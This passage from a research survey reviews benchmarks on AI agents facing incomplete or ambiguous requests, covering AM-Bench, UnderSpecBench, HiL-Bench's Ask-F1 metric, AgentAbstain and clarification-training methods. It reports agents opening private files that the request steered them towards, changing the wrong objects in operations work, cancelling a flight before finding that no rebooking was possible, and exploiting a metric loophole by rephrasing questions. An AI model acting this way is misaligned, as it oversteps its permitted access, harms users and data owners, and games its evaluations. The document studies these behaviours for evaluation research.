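The MCP-Atlas rows are the most trustworthy because that suite has one variant per task. In the other two suites, several variants can share a task, so the full-request scores aren't exactly comparable with the others in the same row. This may explain why GPT-5.2 scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro with facts missing than with the full request. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, so its one-point change there is ordinary variation between runs.

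The way tasks were selected inflates the drop a little. Pu and colleagues kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that three reference models, including GPT-5.2, had already solved, which guarantees those models a score of 100% on the full requests. Some of those successes were probably lucky. But all five models still scored at least 90% on the benign variants without asking, so luck can explain only a small part of a drop to the forties.

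The average drop also depends on the mix of variants, which Pu and colleagues chose. Half of the MCP-Atlas variants are outcome-critical, and the researchers picked those because agents had failed on them. Opus 4.5 solved 14% of them without help. A set with more benign variants would have produced a smaller drop. The amount that agents recover by asking is more informative, because nobody selected variants for it. Opus 4.5 solved 70% of the outcome-critical variants when it could ask.

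Whether a fact is really missing can depend on the agent. On the 31 outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none without a user to ask and 71% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% without a user and 48% with one. Claude presumably remembered much of the information GPT-5.2 had to ask for, or found it in the code.

### Finishing the work and keeping to its rules

Both of these experiments grade a run by its result. But an agent can produce the right result in a way its user would have forbidden, for instance by opening a file of passwords. AM-Bench (Huang et al., October 2026), the largest experiment of this kind, scores the result and the method separately.

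Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks, 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, a suite for comparing harnesses. The tasks include transcribing audio, scheduling meetings and reporting on web traffic. Each task has a full version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran each version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

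In AM-Bench, the goal is the intended result and what counts as finishing. Context covers the files, sources and tools needed to get there. Constraints are limits on what the agent may do or open. Pu and colleagues use "constraint" for details the agent needs to get the answer right, such as a date range. An agent can complete an AM-Bench task without knowing one of its constraints, so the two groups' results for constraints are not comparable.

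Each run gets three scores, all of them against the full version of the task:

- **Completion** is 1 if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps.
- **Compliance** is 1 if the log of its actions shows no breach of the intended restrictions, including any that the request left out.
- **Success** is 1 only if both of the others are 1.

In a directory permissions task, for example, an agent fails Completion if it sets the permissions correctly but skips the final validation step. If it does all the steps but also opens a private audit file, it passes Completion but fails Compliance.

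| Condition | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
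| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut Completion by 57.2 percentage points and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Agents used the most tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) when the context was unclear, probably because they searched through possible sources. Unclear constraints cut Completion by only 2.1 points but cut Compliance by 73.0.

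In one task, the full request asks for the number of lines in a file, while the ambiguous version asks the agent to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. An agent could write an excellent paragraph about the contents and still fail, because the grader checks for the line count. Much of the loss from unclear goals therefore reflects how often agents happened to guess what the experimenters had in mind.

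The 73.0 points should be interpreted more cautiously. In a scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and aren't needed. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warnings, but it also adds the sentence "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that follows this advice and opens the validation packet fails Compliance.

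So the experimenters removed a rule and also encouraged agents to break it. Few people would blame an employee who broke it in the same situation. Every completed run in this condition broke the hidden rules, for all 20 combinations of model and harness. This is very little evidence about the agents' judgement, but it is of some use to the owners of private data, because it shows that agents won't avoid such files on their own when the request steers them towards using them.

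The ambiguous version is a better test of judgement because it still bans clearly secret material but describes the validation packet as part of submitting the work. Compliance was 52.1 points lower than with full information. The agent still has to recognise that a label is misleading, so this difference does not reflect vague wording alone.

### Acting on the wrong object

An experiment can avoid this unfairness by leaving the agent enough evidence to see that the request is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with UnderSpecBench, which tests routine operations work such as deleting old code branches, silencing alerts and rolling back software releases. An instruction might tell the agent to remove "the old one" when several objects fit that description. The agent can see all of them and can stop to ask which one is meant.

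UnderSpecBench has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. Ji and colleagues varied each instruction in three ways: how clearly it states the action (four levels), how exactly it identifies the object (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared live system (two levels). This gives 32 versions per family, or 2,208 in all. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent did what was intended, changed a wrong object, or did more than the task required.

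Ji and colleagues report that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they took action, depending on the model and harness. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. Systems rank differently on the two measures. DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness acted in 83% of its runs, far more than any other system. Its rate of overstepping was among the lowest when it acted, but the highest over all runs.

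Vague references to the object hurt performance most. When the instruction named the object exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs with an action. With the vaguest reference, that share fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1% of runs with an action. Vagueness about the action itself had a smaller effect, lowering the share of safe runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when cues indicated that a mistake would be widespread and permanent (64.0% of cases) as when they indicated that it would be contained (65.5%).

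These rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents at work. Ji and colleagues switched off the step in which a person confirms each action, and several configurations used small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The grader also accepts only one action per task, so it may occasionally reject a defensible alternative. These limitations don't explain the fall from 67.9% to 8.6%, because the agents, tasks and grader were the same at both ends of the scale.

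### Why the best system changes

In AM-Bench, the ranking of agents on clear tasks did not hold for unclear ones, so missing information hurt some agents more than others. The table below averages each model's results over the four harnesses, and its last three columns cover the six unclear conditions together.

| Model | Success, full information | Success, unclear conditions | Runs with a clarification request | Runs that hit the time limit unfinished |
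|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 15.9% | 0.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 15.0% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 18.2% | 17.5% |

The top three models are within two points of each other on clear tasks, so it isn't very surprising that V4 Flash overtakes the two GPT models on unclear ones. GLM-5.3's rise is more striking, from 15 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on clear tasks to almost 7 ahead on unclear ones.

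An agent's score on a complete request depends mostly on whether it can carry out the steps. When the request is incomplete, the score also depends on how the agent interprets it, whether the agent continues at all, and whether it opens files it should have left alone. The GPT models more often left the work unfinished for reasons other than running out of time. They asked questions less often than the other three models, so stopping to wait for a reply is unlikely to explain the difference.

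The ranking also depends on which score is used. With ambiguous constraints, V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its Success was 12.7 points lower because it broke the rules more often. Among the harnesses, Codex succeeded at least once in three tries on 36.1% of the unclear tasks, compared with 28.1% for NullClaw. But NullClaw succeeded on all three tries on 12.1% of the tasks, compared with 9.7% for Codex.

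A buyer also can't find the best combination by choosing the best model and the best harness separately. On unclear tasks, NanoBot had the lowest average Success of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 running in NanoBot had the highest Success of all 20 combinations, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.9% in the same harness.

Some of the ranking probably reflects speed, because each run was limited to 300 seconds. V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its unclear runs and might have ranked higher with a longer limit. When Huang and colleagues excluded every run that hit the limit, the comparison between conditions barely changed, but one of the harness rankings did. Success was 79.2% with full information and between 0% and 35.1% in the unclear conditions. Excluding these runs also doesn't show what the agents would have done with an hour, which matters most for unclear context, where a longer search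 might have found the right source. The differences between conditions are therefore better supported than the differences between systems.

### Estimating what questions could recover

Agents in AM-Bench can ask questions, but nobody answers them. In one run with the goal missing, the agent inspected the policy for a shared directory, changed nothing, and asked which permissions the user wanted. It could hardly have done better without an answer, but it scored 0 for Completion, the same score it would have received for giving up.

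Some of the 57.2-point loss from unclear goals therefore comes from agents sensibly asking questions that went unanswered. The published rates imply that, across the two goal conditions, the agent asked a question and did not succeed in about 21% of runs, and neither asked nor succeeded in about 60%. Unanswered questions exaggerate the loss, but most of it would remain without them.

Huang and colleagues estimated what replies might have achieved. For each run, they calculated

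estimated Success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate across three runs of the same task in which the same model, in the same harness, had full information from the start. A run therefore scores F if the agent asked for clarification and J if it didn't.

Suppose an agent solved the full version of a task in two of three tries. If it asks a question on the version with information removed and then fails, the formula raises its score from 0 to 0.67. If it asks a question and succeeds, the formula lowers its score from 1 to 0.67.

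With the goal missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. The replacement added an average of 0.764 to those runs through failures that became likely successes, and took away 0.009 through successes that became less certain. The overall gain is

0.318 × (0.764 − 0.009) ≈ 0.24

or 24 percentage points, which lifts Success from 12.5% to about 36.6%. With constraints missing, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs. Each of those gained 0.648 on average and none lost anything, so the gain is 0.049 × 0.648, or about 3 points.

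Huang and colleagues conclude that clarification would leave most constraint violations unresolved. That holds for the questions agents actually asked, but if every agent had asked in every run, the formula would have given the full-information score of 76.5% in every condition. The gain was small because agents rarely asked, and it is hard to see why an agent would ask about a rule when nothing in the request hints that one exists.

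The formula tends to overstate the benefit of each question because it is based on the assumption that the reply supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the beginning. It also leaves out any rule the agent broke before asking. Agents have recovered less in experiments with simulated users. Those that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested stayed below their Full scores even when they had to ask, and Pu and colleagues suggest that an early gap can cause further failures later in the work.

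Agents might ask the user questions more often if the harness made asking easy. In UnderSpecBench, a small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of its runs in OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking questions explains the difference, but they didn't test this. In AM-Bench, agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of unclear runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other harnesses. With the estimated replies included, NullClaw's Success rises from 19.9% to 36.0% and passes Codex's.

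### Do deletions resemble what people leave out?

Experimenters tend to remove the information whose absence will do the most harm, whereas people usually leave out what they take to be obvious. Pu and colleagues' software, for example, prioritizes removing facts that are both critical and hard to guess. Such experiments show what can happen when one of these facts is missing, but not how often ordinary requests lack one.

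Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared the wording of their summaries with that of SWE-bench issues that human reviewers had marked as underspecified. The real issues left out something important, but they contained more code, error messages, links and instructions for reproducing the fault, along with half-finished sentences. Because the artificial summaries contain less detail, the Hidden setting is probably harder than most vague requests from real users. The researchers couldn't use the real issues in the main experiment because no complete versions exist to compare them with.

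Deleting information can also make an instruction sound unnatural, which could alert an agent that something is missing. One of Pu and colleagues' tasks asks for spreadsheet values to be "horizontally centered in their cells". After the deletion, the agent must "make sure all cell values are in their cells". In a trial with Gemini 3 Flash on tasks from TheAgentCompany, replacing facts with vague phrases such as "the file" reduced success more than deleting them did. The agent solved 29.6% of the variants with deletions at least once, but only 19.2% of those with vague phrases. Pu and colleagues think that a vague phrase encourages a confident guess.

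AM-Bench reports the opposite, with lower Success for missing information than for ambiguous information in all three pairs of conditions. The results may conflict because the two groups count different things as vague. For example, Pu and colleagues replace an exact colour code with "a specific shade of blue", which removes the code as completely as deleting it would. The ambiguous versions in AM-Bench often keep useful details that the versions with missing information drop, such as the name of the tool for submitting the work. Neither result supports a general rule about whether missing or ambiguous information is worse.

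*SWE-Clar* (2026) offers a partial check on these results using requests from real clients. It builds its tasks from well-paid software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and asks agents to clarify an incomplete request before writing the program. Across nine frontier models, clarification improved the software, but not to the level the models reached with complete requirements. The pattern found with artificial deletions therefore seems to carry over to paid work.

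All of these experiments need a complete version of the request to compare with, so none of them can cover ill-defined tasks.

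## Experiments on whether systems ask when they should

In most of the experiments described so far, either the prompt required the agent to ask questions or nobody answered the ones it asked. To test whether an agent asks when it should, designers need someone to answer its questions and a scoring rule that rewards good questions and penalises unnecessary ones.

Early datasets lacked such a rule. AmbigQA (2020) presents single questions with several defensible answers. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a static test of whether a system can match a question to all its valid answers. ClariQ (2020) concerns dialogue systems that produce clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) points out that early work of this kind studied how to ask and left the decision of when to ask to others. A needless question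 carried no penalty in these short exchanges, because there was no work to interrupt and nobody counted the user's time.

### Why needless questions must cost something

A question is worth asking if the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the trouble a mistake would cause, is greater than the trouble of answering. Suppose the furniture company's manager needs two minutes to say which quarter she meant, and an hour to have a wrong report redone. The agent should then ask whenever its guess has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong.

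A system's best strategy is to ask about everything if the benchmark answers questions and scores only the finished work, and to guess if the benchmark counts every question as a failure. A designer who wants to measure judgement about when to ask has to penalise both silent assumptions and needless questions.

Counting a system's questions reveals little about whether it asks when it should. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with information removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every session had information missing. Some of the gaps were harmless and others were fatal to the task, so 52% could be too high or too low.

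### How HiL-Bench plants its gaps

The most thorough attempt to score both errors is HiL-Bench, which researchers at the data and evaluation company Scale AI released in April 2026. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn a plain-English question into a database query in SQL. Human experts planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total.

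About 42% of the gaps are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. One database question is for the number of "quick pit stops", without defining "quick". Another is about countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently.

Every gap had to meet seven criteria:

1. **Realism.** The gap could plausibly occur in real engineering or data work.
2. **Criticality.** Work that ignores the gap is wrong or unusable.
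3. **Objectivity.** The gap has a single resolution, stated as an exact value or behaviour.
4. **Vast search space.** The agent can't find the resolution by guessing or by trying every option. A missing number of retries would not qualify, because an experienced developer would guess three.
5. **Independence.** Resolving one gap doesn't reveal the resolution of another.
6. **No contamination.** The resolution appears nowhere in the files, data or tests that the agent can see.
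7. **Non-contrived.** The gap grows out of the existing task and doesn't introduce a requirement that no engineer would think of.

The third criterion excludes ill-defined tasks because it requires that somebody know the exact answer. The fourth and sixth criteria make asking the only reliable way to get that answer.

Most of the gaps cannot be seen from the request alone. An agent may have to open the database before it learns that seven similarly labelled columns could each hold the "overall" rating. Elfeki and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and someone to ask, but no access to the databases. It asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it had access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the conflicting statements are often both in the request.

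The agent asks questions through a tool called `ask_human`, which uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the stored resolution. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It resolves at most one gap per question and rejects questions it classifies as too broad, though a helpful colleague would probably give a useful reply to a broad question or one that covers several gaps. In a check against human labels, the tool recognised 91% of the valid questions.

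### Ask-F1, and the behaviour it rewards

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with two fractions. **Precision** is the share of its questions that target a planted gap. **Recall** is the share of planted gaps that it resolves by asking. An agent that asks one excellent question and guesses the rest has perfect precision and poor recall, while one that asks about everything has the opposite. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

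Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. In Elfeki and colleagues' example, a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which hit a gap. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average would be a respectable 44%, but

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 0.128 / 0.88 ≈ 14.5%

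The formula also sets the trade-off between asking needless questions and missing gaps. If every useful question resolves a different gap, an agent that has asked n questions about a task with k gaps, and hit r of them, has an Ask-F1 of 2r / (n + k). One more question, with probability p of hitting a new gap, raises the expected score only if p is greater than r / (n + k), which is half the current score. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 62% therefore lowers its expected score if it asks a question with less than a 31% chance of hitting a new gap.

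The manager with the sales report would want the agent to ask even if there were only a 1 in 30 chance that the question was needed. An agent tuned to maximise Ask-F1 would leave her with more wrong reports than she would accept, although the metric might be about right for a busy user who is not much harmed by mistakes. The formula also has a small loophole. An agent appears to gain precision by rephrasing a question that has already worked, because repeats count as relevant questions.

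### Reading the April results

Elfeki and colleagues tested four models in a harness called SWE-agent. The pass rates in the table are pass@3.

| Tasks | Model | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, gaps and `ask_human` | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
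| Database | GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
| Software | GPT-5.3 Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |

Elfeki and colleagues interpret the drop from the third column to the fourth as a "judgment gap". All four models could do most of the work when they had the facts, and they had a way to get them.

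Part of the fall comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They started with tasks that the best models solved about 90% of the time with full information, and kept a modified task only if reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without `ask_human`. An agent that never asks is therefore bound to drop from about 90% to about 5%, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much a typical unclear request lowers performance. How much the agent recovers when it can ask is more informative. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 regained a little under half of the lost performance.

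The pass rate also makes the models' questioning look worse than it was, because an agent has to close every gap to pass. With a 62% chance of resolving each of four gaps, and with the four chances independent, an agent closes all of them in

0.62⁴ ≈ 0.15

or 15% of runs. The chance of doing so at least once in three runs is 1 − 0.85³, or about 38%, exactly what Opus 4.6 scored. The same calculation with Gemini's 60% recall gives 34%, which is also its actual score. So a model that found three gaps in five, and did everything else right, would still fail most of the tasks.

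The calculated pass rate is far too low for GPT-5.4 Pro. With 23% recall, the model should pass less than 1% of the database tasks in three tries, but it passed 17%. Its questions probably close every gap in a few tasks and hardly any in the others. The benchmark's two headline numbers don't show whether successful questions are concentrated in this way or spread thinly over all the tasks.

On the database tasks, the models rank in the same order by Ask-F1 and by pass rate. On the software tasks, the model with the lowest Ask-F1, Opus 4.6, had the highest pass rate. (The published software scores are all slightly lower than the published precision and recall imply, perhaps because of how the researchers averaged them, but Opus comes last either way.) Opus asked 4.7 questions per task, while the other models asked between 1.5 and 2.7. Many of its extra questions were irrelevant, which lowers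 Ask-F1 without making the program any worse. Its pass-rate lead over Gemini is only seven or eight tasks out of 150 and could be luck, but its lead over the two GPT models is less likely to be.

Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap in their information, and Gemini's questions on the database tasks were often too broad. The most emphasised finding is that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That is nine of 20 failures, all from the version of the database tasks in which Claude had nobody to ask. With `ask_human` available, the figure was 40% of another 20. The pattern may be real, but so few cases are weak evidence that it is a stable trait of the model.

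### Scores since April

Models have improved a great deal on HiL-Bench. In April, Opus 4.6 had the best combined pass rate, at 24%. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale AI's leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error exceed four points, so these three are effectively tied. The metric is unlabeled, but the scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of about 300 (239 for Muse Wonder), so they are presumably pass@3 over both kinds of task.

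The four-gap calculation implies that a system can reach a pass@3 of 80% with a recall of only about 80%, so the leading models may still miss one gap in five. Pass@3 also overstates the reliability of systems that succeed only some of the time, because one success in three attempts is enough to pass.

The current scores are not fully comparable with April's. The current list gives Opus 4.6 a score of 38.3%, up from its original 24%, without explanation. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. There may also be a conflict of interest, because Meta makes the Muse Spark models and presumably Muse Wonder, and *Life After Llama* reports that it bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. But two other companies' models score within the margin of error of Muse Wonder, and GPT-5.3 Codex still scores 4.3% on the same list, so most of the rise probably reflects a change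 in how newer models behave.

HiL-Bench scores still separate models that ordinary coding tests can no longer tell apart. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired and fully specified SWE-Bench Pro but scores 57.0% on HiL-Bench. AM-Bench gives the HiL-Bench ranking some support. Of the four models tested on both, GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest HiL-Bench score and the lowest success rate on AM-Bench's unclear tasks.

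### The same model in a different harness

All these scores come from SWE-agent, with a prompt telling the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve from its surroundings. Commercial coding tools come with different instructions. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran HiL-Bench tasks in several of these tools as shipped. GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, reached a pass@3 of 7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code 3%. The same models score about 40% and 42% on the SWE-agent leaderboard, though Trinh and colleagues may have used only some of the tasks.

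The commercial tools have built-in functions for asking the user questions, but the agents rarely used them. Trinh and colleagues partly blame the harnesses, some of which discourage or block questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code.

They then added `ask_human` and wrote detailed guidance on when and how to ask. The best version raised Codex from 7% to 53% and Claude Code from 3% to 15%. Codex responded most to blunt instructions, such as a warning that it would fail the task if it did not ask. Claude Code responded more to guidance that no longer let it skip a question when the existing code seemed to imply an answer than to blunt instructions. Guidance that helped in one harness sometimes made results worse in another.

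The more forceful instructions require an agent to ask even when the code implies an answer, so it will ask its user needless questions on ordinary tasks. HiL-Bench's precision measure catches irrelevant questions, but every task has at least three gaps, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent refrains from asking when a request is complete.

### Pairing each unclear task with a clear one

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fills that gap by presenting every task in two versions, with 263 pairs across 42 simulated workplaces. In one version, everything is in order and the agent should do the work. The other version makes a single change to the request, the data or the tools, after which the agent should refuse or ask. The agent can detect five kinds of change before starting work: a missing detail, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, unusually high stakes, or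 a missing tool. Three other kinds appear only during the work: a tool that fails, evidence that conflicts, or a new risk.

The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts scores 0%, as does one that always refuses. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability p gets both versions right with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

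Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues check the log of the agent's actions as well as its final message. This exposed agents that took an irreversible step and only then objected, which a grader that read only the final message could have counted as proper caution. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, some agents cancelled the flight, then found no suitable seat and reported the problem, leaving the customer without a flight.

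AgentAbstain gives the same credit for refusing as for asking, so its scores measure whether agents stop at the right moment but not whether they ask useful questions. Each model attempted each task only once. Language models generated all the tasks, but three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94 of them well designed.

Another way to test for needless questions is to plant facts that don't matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) does this with 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. An operator holds facts that the agent lacks, and an optimisation program identifies which of them would change the best plan. The others sound similar but change nothing. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better aimed than questions chosen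 without regard to the decision. The models' first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks without the missing facts and on 5–28% with them.

### Search agents and short coding problems

The same difficulty appears in web research. Tao and colleagues' DiscoBench has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, each of which takes several searches to answer. Annotators removed details to make one to three steps in each question ambiguous, so that, for example, several people or versions of a product could fit the description. In a little over a quarter of cases, the description is wrong. At each step the agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user, who supplies a clue.

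| Model | Correct answers, no hint | Correct answers, reminded to ask | Questions per task, no hint | Questions per task, reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The tasks contain 2.2 ambiguous steps on average, so without a hint, even the model that asked the most questions asked fewer than half as many as it needed. The questions models did ask were usually good. Qwen3.6-Max rarely asked, but the graders accepted 94.7% of its questions.

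A reminder that requests might be ambiguous helped models notice ambiguity much more than it helped them answer correctly. Averaged over ten models, the score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while correct answers rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. Many models kept searching when they should have asked, and this had worse results than guessing. That comparison may slightly understate how well searching works, since agents probably search longest on the hardest questions.

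Asking is easier when the request is short. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven systems in scripted conversations about 2,250 ambiguous versions of 750 short programming problems. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical details, taking an average of 1.5 turns per detail, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. The average excludes details that the system never recovered, so a system can do well on it by asking one easy question and giving up. A separate combined score corrects for this. Every ClarEval problem is ambiguous and the test is about questions from the start, whereas in longer work models have to notice the gaps first. The high scores therefore fit the evidence from DiscoBench that models can write good questions once they are looking for gaps.

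### How late is too late

An agent can also ask a good question too late. To measure this, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of the shortened tasks from LHAW and supplied the missing fact at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through a task, whether or not the agent had asked.

On the tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, agents solved 80% of the tasks at least once in three tries when they had the full request, and 40% when a fact about the goal was missing. When agents received that fact 10% of the way through a task, success rose to 78%. It was only 50% when they received the fact 30% of the way through, and 39% at 70%, which is no better than never receiving it. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent had to ask about the goal in its first or second action to get most of the benefit.

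Facts about which data to use remained somewhat useful for longer, probably because agents can find some of them on their own. Gulati and colleagues also state that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their figures don't support that as a general rule. On software tasks with a missing constraint, agents that received the constraint 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for agents that never received it.

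When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could choose when to ask, their first questions came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, too late for most questions about the goal to help. HiL-Bench seems to favor asking later, since an agent can't see most of the gaps in its tasks until it has explored. An agent can meet both demands by reading the files and data first, without changing anything, and asking before it commits to an approach.

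### Making systems ask better

A system can get better at asking questions without a new model. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a design in which one agent checks whether a request is incomplete and another writes the code. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with information removed, a single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2% of the tasks, and the multi-agent design solved 69.4%. The multi-agent design also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones. Separating the jobs may explain the gain, because each step a single coding agent completes makes its current reading of the request look more settled, and an agent that only looks for gaps avoids this effect. The leaked solutions to SWE-bench Verified may have raised both figures, but probably by about the same amount.

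A simpler approach separates two kinds of doubt within one prompt. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates its confidence in its next action and, separately, its uncertainty about the request, on a scale from 0 (only one correct solution) to 1 (critical details are missing). If the uncertainty rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. The operator can lower the threshold where mistakes are more serious. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, make a similar separation for agents that call tools. Their method tracks the possible values of each setting a tool needs and uses them to choose the next question and decide when to stop asking.

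Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. It also received a final reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found. Training on 120 tasks of one kind raised its Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also completed more tasks, and training on only one kind of task improved its questions on the other.

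The reward penalizes needless questions less than Ask-F1 does. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, enough to offset the penalties for five questions that find nothing. The model's precision rose along with its recall, so it must have learned something about what to ask about, rather than just exploiting this tolerance by asking about everything. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. It may instead have learned that tasks in this format always contain several gaps, which would also carry over from databases to software. Testing the trained model on complete requests would help distinguish these explanations. The held-out tests were also small, with 30 tasks of each kind.

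CIGAsk, the training method that Li, Wu and Meng propose, includes clear requests from the start. One part of its reward concerns when to ask. With an ambiguous question, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. With a clear question, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for staying quiet. The other part concerns how useful a question was. A second model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

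information gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4 (about 1.39), and the question earns 0.3 times that (about 0.42). A polite question that gets no useful information earns roughly zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar idea to agents that change orders or book services.

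Li, Wu and Meng tested CIGAsk on questions about financial tables, such as one about a company's tax losses when the table lists two years. Before training, a small model that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than asking equally often on both. After training, it asked on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones, and its answer score rose from 0.48 to 0.80.

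These are large gains, but a user might still find the trained model tiresome, because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its requests would be unnecessary.

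## Experiments with requirements that conflict

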